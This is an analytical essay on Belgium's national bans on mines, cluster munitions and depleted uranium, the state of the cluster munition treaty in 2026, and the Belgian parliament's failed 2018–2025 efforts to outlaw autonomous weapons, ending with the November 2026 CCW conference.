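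Belgian law was therefore not the model for the treaty's exclusion. The drafters took much of the treaty's structure from the Mine Ban Treaty but settled the exclusion through bargaining among states with different arsenals. Austria had to amend its statute in 2009 to match the exclusion. A state that legislates before a treaty is agreed may also have to amend its law, or keep two slightly inconsistent definitions.

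### Other causes, and other weapons

PAX gives no evidence for the word "crucial", though it had inside knowledge of the campaign because its predecessor, Pax Christi Netherlands, sat on the coalition's steering committee. Human Rights Watch and Landmine Action co-chaired the coalition, so they had every reason to celebrate national successes. They call the Belgian law the most notable of these before the Lebanon war, but attribute what followed mainly to the war and Norway's initiative. Rouppert's *La Convention sur les armes à sous-munitions* (2009), a report for the Brussels research group GRIP, also describes Belgium as a pioneer, but attributes the treaty's success to other factors: the informal process, its focus on a single type of weapon, and pressure on governments from campaigners and survivors.

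The Oslo Process would probably have started without the Belgian law. Norway already had doubts about its own stocks, the six states behind the CCW proposal had no such laws, and the Lebanon war would have happened anyway. A treaty by 2008 would have been much less likely without Norway or another government willing to take its place. The CCW's members discussed cluster munitions for another year after Norway left to start its own process, and in November 2007 they could agree only to "negotiate a proposal".

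The law probably contributed earlier, by showing that a NATO member with stocks and an arms industry could ban cluster munitions outright at a time when many campaigners were asking for less. This made a ban easier to argue for, though the effect was far from crucial.

Mines and cluster munitions are also a selective sample, because they are the two cases in which a treaty followed a Belgian law. The record looks less impressive when two other weapons are included.

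| Weapon | Belgian measure | Treaty banning it |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines | Statute, 1995 | 1997; Belgium is a party |
| Cluster munitions | Statute, 2006 | 2008; Belgium is a party |
| Depleted uranium ammunition and armour | Statute, 2007 | None |
| Nuclear weapons | Bill, 2009; never became law | 2017; Belgium has not joined |

Depleted uranium is a dense metal that armies use in armour-piercing ammunition and tank armour. On 22 March 2007 the Belgian parliament voted unanimously to ban ammunition and armour containing it, again the first in the world to do so. According to the British Campaign Against Depleted Uranium's *Belgium Bans Uranium Weapons & Armour*, the law was to take effect two years after publication, partly to give the government time to promote it abroad. The Flemish liberals also wanted to know whether other countries would follow. Campaigners were convinced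 that some soon would, but nearly two decades later there is still no treaty banning depleted uranium weapons.

Belgium gave up little by banning uranium ammunition, since its forces did not use it. Members also deleted the word "weapon" from the text at the last minute so that the ban would not cover the American nuclear bombs at the Kleine Brogel air base. Those bombs and Belgium's NATO membership help explain why the 2009 nuclear bill failed and why Belgium has not joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states adopted in July 2017.

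Four cases are too few to calculate a success rate, and the weapons differ in many ways. But they show that a Belgian law is neither sufficient nor necessary for a treaty, since Belgium's ban on depleted uranium weapons has not led to one and the nuclear treaty came about without a Belgian law. In all three treaties, a group of governments organised negotiations in a forum where the weapon's owners had no veto. Canada and its partners did this for mines, and Norway's group did it for cluster munitions. Austria, Ireland and Mexico, all members of Norway's group, were among the sponsors of the nuclear talks. No group of governments has organised such negotiations for depleted uranium.

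### The treaty in 2026

The Convention on Cluster Munitions had 112 parties in September 2026, and 12 more states had signed but not ratified it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026). China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States have not joined. A working paper for the treaty's review conference acknowledges that new states have been joining more slowly (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026).

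The parties have largely kept the treaty's central obligations. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the coalition's annual monitoring report, finds no reported or alleged use by any party since 2008. Forty-two parties have destroyed all the stocks they declared, which held 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions. This is far more than national bans had achieved, since Belgium's entire stock held about 10 million submunitions.

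The treaty's influence on states outside it is less secure. The Pentagon announced in 2008 that from 2018 it would stop using cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 percent, but it dropped that deadline in 2017. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the annual UN General Assembly resolution supporting the treaty. Russia cast the only other vote against the resolution, and 138 states voted in favour, including 25 that are not parties to the treaty.

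Lithuania was the first state to leave the treaty. Its parliament voted to withdraw in July 2024, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. The government argued that Russia had used cluster munitions extensively in Ukraine and would not hesitate to use them against NATO. It also noted that, among the NATO members bordering Russia, only Lithuania and Norway had given up cluster munitions. The treaty forbids withdrawal during an armed conflict, so a state that fears invasion has a reason to leave beforehand.

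Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of which is party to the treaty, used cluster munitions. The weapons were also used in May 2026 in the north of Mali, which is a party, but monitors could not establish by whom. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports that monitors also could not verify allegations that Israel used them in Lebanon, or that Israel or the United States used them in Iran. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine. That total is among the highest the monitoring project has recorded.

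Production has also resumed in places where it seemed to have ended. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped, but in September 2025 it signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States.

Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026) quotes the head of Cambodia's mine action centre as saying that the parties met in Vientiane in September 2026 and condemned any use of cluster munitions by anyone. He also accused Thailand of scattering six to seven million submunitions, including M85s, on Cambodian territory. Cambodia was a party to that conflict and has not joined the treaty either.

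In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkish stocks. Handicap International reports that private companies from Türkiye, the United States and Bulgaria were to carry out the transfer. Bulgaria is a party to the treaty, which makes this case more awkward for the treaty's members.

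## Belgium's attempts to ban autonomous weapons by the same law, 2018 to 2026

Between 2018 and 2025, Belgium's lower house, the Chamber of Representatives, adopted a resolution against autonomous weapon systems but did not pass any of the three bills to ban them. Each bill would have amended the Weapons Act, which already prohibits mines and cluster munitions.

### The resolution of July 2018

Campaigners call autonomous weapon systems "killer robots", and the Chamber used that name in its resolution of 19 July 2018. Members adopted it by 126 votes to none, with 12 abstentions, according to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Voorstel van resolutie om de inzet van "killer robots" en gewapende drones*. The text, printed as the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Résolution visant à interdire l'utilisation, par la Défense belge, de robots tueurs* (2018), makes four requests to the federal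 government:

- work in the UN, and particularly the CCW, on an internationally recognised definition of killer robots;
- campaign with like-minded states for a worldwide ban on the use of fully automated killer robots and armed drones;
- ensure that the Belgian armed forces never deploy killer robots in military operations;
- support civilian uses of robotics.

A resolution cannot prohibit anything, although this one's title uses the word "prohibiting" for the use of killer robots and armed drones by the Belgian armed forces. The press repeated the word, for instance in The Brussels Times' *Ministry of Defence interested in robot project*. The Weapons Act's list did not change, so a company that built an autonomous weapon in Belgium committed no new offence. The title is also broader than the text, because the request about Belgium's own forces mentions killer robots but not armed drones.

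The government did not treat the resolution as binding. The Chamber had asked for a worldwide ban, but Belgium argued for a non-binding political declaration at a UN conference in Geneva, according to *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 8 juin 2006* (Aerts and Maouane, 2024).

Parliament later changed its mind about armed drones without having to repeal anything. In 2019 Belgium bought SkyGuardian drones, remotely piloted aircraft that can carry weapons. The next government left them unarmed, largely because left-leaning parties objected, according to Belga News Agency's *Belgium moves ahead with plans to arm its SkyGuardian drones*. The Chamber's defence committee then approved a new resolution in favour of arming them, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium finally agrees to arm its drone fleet*, and the committee that oversees defence purchases cleared the tender.

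### Three bills to amend the Weapons Act

The defence committee rejected the earliest bill, DOC 54 3494, during the same parliamentary term as the resolution. The next one, DOC 55 0322, came from Kris Verduyckt of the Flemish socialist party Vooruit and got much further. The committee discussed it at seven meetings between May 2021 and April 2024 (Ponthier, 2024, *Rapport de la première lecture*). On 17 April 2024, members approved both the definition of the weapons and their addition to the prohibited list by 9 votes to 4. Darya Safai of the Flemish nationalist N-VA then requested a second reading, which the Chamber's rules allow. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended.

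That summer, Staf Aerts and eight other members of the green Ecolo-Groen group introduced DOC 56 0095, a near copy of Verduyckt's bill. On 26 March 2025 the committee unanimously approved the new bill's first article, a formality about the constitutional basis, but rejected the three articles containing the ban by 12 votes to 4. The debate is in Ponthier's *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 8 juin 2006* (2025).

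The committee had reversed itself in eleven months on nearly the same text. An election had changed its membership, and Vooruit and the Christian democrats of cd&v now governed with N-VA. Hendrik Bogaert of cd&v had supported Verduyckt's bill, but Nawal Farih, also of cd&v, argued against a national ban in the later debate.

Ponthier does not say who cast the 12 votes. The greens, the French-speaking socialists (PS) and the far-left PVDA-PTB held five of the committee's 17 seats, and the other parties, including Vooruit, held the remaining 12. Vooruit therefore probably voted against a text that one of its own members had written. Aerts asked the governing parties several times to explain their votes, but they did not answer.

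### What the Aerts bill would have prohibited

The Aerts bill covered weapon systems that, "without human control", can select, seek, identify or detect a human target or a target where a human is present, and can attack that human or target. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Articles adoptés en première lecture* (2024) contains an almost identical definition, which the committee had approved that year. But Verduyckt had dropped the word "lethal" from the weapons' name, and Aerts's bill restored it.

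The Council of State, which advises parliament on the legal quality of bills, found the definition precise enough and broadly in line with common usage. Its one reservation, set out in *Avis du Conseil d'État No 77.124/4 du 13 novembre 2024* (2024), was that a lethal system need not select and attack people. The opinion cites a definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which covers any system that selects and attacks "targets" without human intervention. The Council accepted that legislators could choose a narrower definition, particularly for a ban with criminal penalties, but advised them to make their intention clear.

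The difference between the two definitions matters most for missile defence:

| Weapon | Aerts bill, read literally | Red Cross definition |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that an operator steers onto its target | Permitted | Not autonomous |
| Loitering munition that finds and strikes crewed vehicles by itself | Prohibited | Autonomous |
| Automatic missile defence system that can attack only missiles | Permitted | Autonomous |
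| Automatic air defence system that can also attack crewed aircraft | Prohibited | Autonomous |
| Remotely piloted armed drone | Permitted | Not autonomous |

A loitering munition circles over an area, then dives onto a target and explodes. The bill would prohibit one that can work both with and without an operator, even if the army always used it with an operator, because the definition depends on what the weapon can do. An incoming missile has nobody on board, so a system that shoots down only missiles falls outside the bill. A remotely piloted drone such as the SkyGuardian would be legal as long as a person chooses the target and decides to fire.

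After the Council's opinion, Aerts proposed deleting "lethal" and aligning the definition with the Red Cross's. He presented this as a more balanced text that could attract wider support. But if the new wording followed the Red Cross definition as the Council had quoted it, it would also have banned automatic missile defence. The Red Cross had not asked for that. Its representatives told the committee in 2021 that states should ban systems that are unpredictable or that attack people, and strictly regulate the rest. The committee rejected Aerts's amendments by the same 12 votes to 4.

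### Why a function is harder to ban than a device

Autonomy has no physical sign that an inspector could find, unlike the submunitions inside a cluster bomb. Elizabeth Minor of Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, told the 2021 hearing that the term refers to a way of functioning, not to particular hardware. Her published testimony, *Leadership at the Belgian parliament on regulating autonomous weapons*, describes systems that match sensor data to a target profile and apply force without further approval. Such a function can be built into a tank, a fighter aircraft or a warship. Two drones could differ only in their software, and an update could turn a legal one into a prohibited one.

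Human control also depends partly on how soldiers use a weapon. Minor explained that an operator has less control the longer a system runs and the larger the area it covers. But the Weapons Act bans making, selling, importing and storing a weapon, all of which happen before anyone uses it. Its drafters therefore had to define autonomous weapons by what they can do, and such a definition can't easily account for limits on time and place that commanders set later.

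The bill also did not make clear how much human control a weapon needs to escape the ban. Its explanatory note refers to weapons without "meaningful" human intervention, but the article says only "without human control". A manufacturer could argue that a soldier who chooses when and where to launch a munition is controlling it, and the argument might succeed because judges read criminal provisions strictly. The Council of State did not discuss this problem.

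Naessens (2025), an air force officer on Belgium's negotiating team in Geneva, asks how anyone can regulate autonomous weapons when they have no agreed definition. The cluster munition law had a milder version of this difficulty, because its anti-armour exemption depends on what a munition can do and how it explodes, but legislators could check those properties against a known rocket.

Minor recommended a treaty that would ban some systems and set rules for using the others, such as limits on area and duration. A list of prohibited weapons can provide only the bans. A national ban could still be useful, but Belgium would need separate rules for the autonomous systems it kept.

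### The arguments in committee

Opponents most often objected that a Belgian ban would not bind Belgium's adversaries. Theo Francken of N-VA said that Ukraine needed autonomous weapons to win its war and that Russia used them without restraint. Farih argued that a national ban would not stop other countries from developing the technology and that Belgium had to be able to fight on equal terms. Aerts asked whether members would reason the same way if Russia used chemical or biological weapons.

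His comparison shows that an enemy's use of a weapon is not enough to justify adopting it. But treaties already ban chemical and biological weapons, whereas the committee was deciding whether to give up a weapon before a treaty existed. Giving up autonomous weapons could also weaken Belgium's military much more than the 2006 ban did, because the army was already about to retire the system that fired its cluster munitions.

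Peter Buysrogge of N-VA, the 2018 resolution's main author, worried about defensive systems. He argued that automatic air defence could save lives and perform better than systems that rely on people, and that offensive and defensive weapons were often very hard to tell apart. Verduyckt replied that his bill covered only offensive weapons aimed at people. But the bill's definition contains no such limit, and it covers automatic air defence systems that can attack crewed aircraft. Buysrogge's worry was therefore justified for those systems, but not for ones that can attack only missiles. Bogaert suggested the better test of whether the target is an object or a person. Minor had also advised the committee not to rely on the distinction between offence and defence.

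Ponthier, who wrote the committee's reports and sat for the far-right Vlaams Belang, argued that AI could find and attack targets more accurately than soldiers and did not feel stress or fear. The Belgian Red Cross had answered much of this in 2021. Its representatives said that between a weapon's launch and its strike, a soldier may surrender or be wounded, and a house may stop being a military target. Judging such changes requires human reasoning, and the person who launches an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Greater accuracy would reduce some mistakes, but it would not by itself enable a machine to judge whether an attack was still lawful.

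Members also disagreed about who would be responsible for an unlawful attack. Ponthier said it would be whoever set the weapon's parameters. Daan Kayser of PAX, who spoke at the 2021 hearing, thought it unclear whether to blame the machine, the commander or the programmer.

Francken said that the Belgian arms manufacturer FN Herstal was fully engaged in this field and that a total ban on research and development was unrealistic. The rocket industry had given figures for jobs and sales in 2006, but Francken gave none. Verduyckt had said that his bill was not directed against AI or scientific research. This is largely correct, because the Weapons Act bans manufacture but not research. A company could therefore probably study the technology legally but not build a working prototype, which would make military research much less attractive to a business.

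Ponthier also argued that states should follow international practice, which was moving towards more autonomy, and should not try to make international law on their own. Christophe Lacroix of the PS replied that Belgium had repeatedly shown that small states could lead by banning weapons such as cluster bombs and mines, and Aerts said international law builds on the work of such pioneers. A state does not need anyone's permission to give up a weapon, so a Belgian ban would not impose a rule on other states, whether or not they chose to follow it.

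Supporters had used the precedent from the start. The 2018 resolution cites the mine and cluster munition treaties as cases in which Belgium played a leading role. Verduyckt made the same argument for his bill and added Belgium's ban on seal hunting, which he said countries around the world had followed. Kayser mentioned the 1996 and 2006 bans, and Aerts and Maouane included Belgium's work against chemical weapons and arms trafficking. None of them mentioned Belgium's 2007 ban on depleted uranium weapons, which did not lead to a treaty.

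### Support for an international ban

Several members who opposed or doubted a national ban wanted an international one. Farih said Belgium should take the lead in seeking a binding worldwide prohibition. When Buysrogge explained in 2024 why N-VA would not back Verduyckt's bill, he said he preferred the approach of a proposed resolution calling for a treaty. Defossé, Lacroix and other green, socialist, Christian democratic and Flemish liberal members signed amendments to that proposal.

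Belgium's chief of defence also supported a ban. Aerts quoted his written opinion to the committee: "in that sense, I am in favour of a ban on autonomous weapon systems" (in translation). This weakens the claim that the military saw any ban as a threat to Belgium's security. But "in that sense" refers to an earlier passage that Aerts did not quote, and it is unclear from the sentence whether he meant a national or an international ban.

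Belgium meanwhile chaired the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons in 2021, and Kayser credited its leadership with encouraging Austria, Finland, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland to move towards a treaty. He had a reason to be generous, as a campaigner addressing Belgian legislators, but his account shows that Belgium could have some influence without a statute.

Kayser also told the committee that Belgium could be the first state to ban the development and trade of fully autonomous weapons, which implies that he knew of no such law in November 2021. Verduyckt mentioned similar initiatives in Austria and the Netherlands. Lacroix said the French defence ministry's ethics committee had concluded that leaving decisions on the use of weapons to AI would violate the French constitution. The opinion was advisory, and Lacroix wanted to know whether the argument also applied in Belgium.

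### The CCW conference of November 2026

In 2023 CCW members asked their expert group to draft elements of an "instrument", which could be a treaty or a weaker text. By September 2025, 42 states considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

In October 2026 Belgium joined Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing negotiations on a new CCW protocol. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that they wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand had also sponsored the failed cluster munition proposal at the CCW in November 2006, but Belgium had not, even though it had its own ban. Belgium helped to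 lead the 2026 push for a treaty on autonomous weapons after its own parliament had rejected a ban on them.

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee at the CCW's review conference, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations a year in 2027 and 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

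The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Halfway through, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings.

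Early on 21 November the 128 participating states agreed to start drafting an instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). They did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the deal a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, said that delaying a binding instrument put civilians at risk. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

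The CCW still works by consensus, so some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to negotiate outside it, as Norway and its partners did for cluster munitions.
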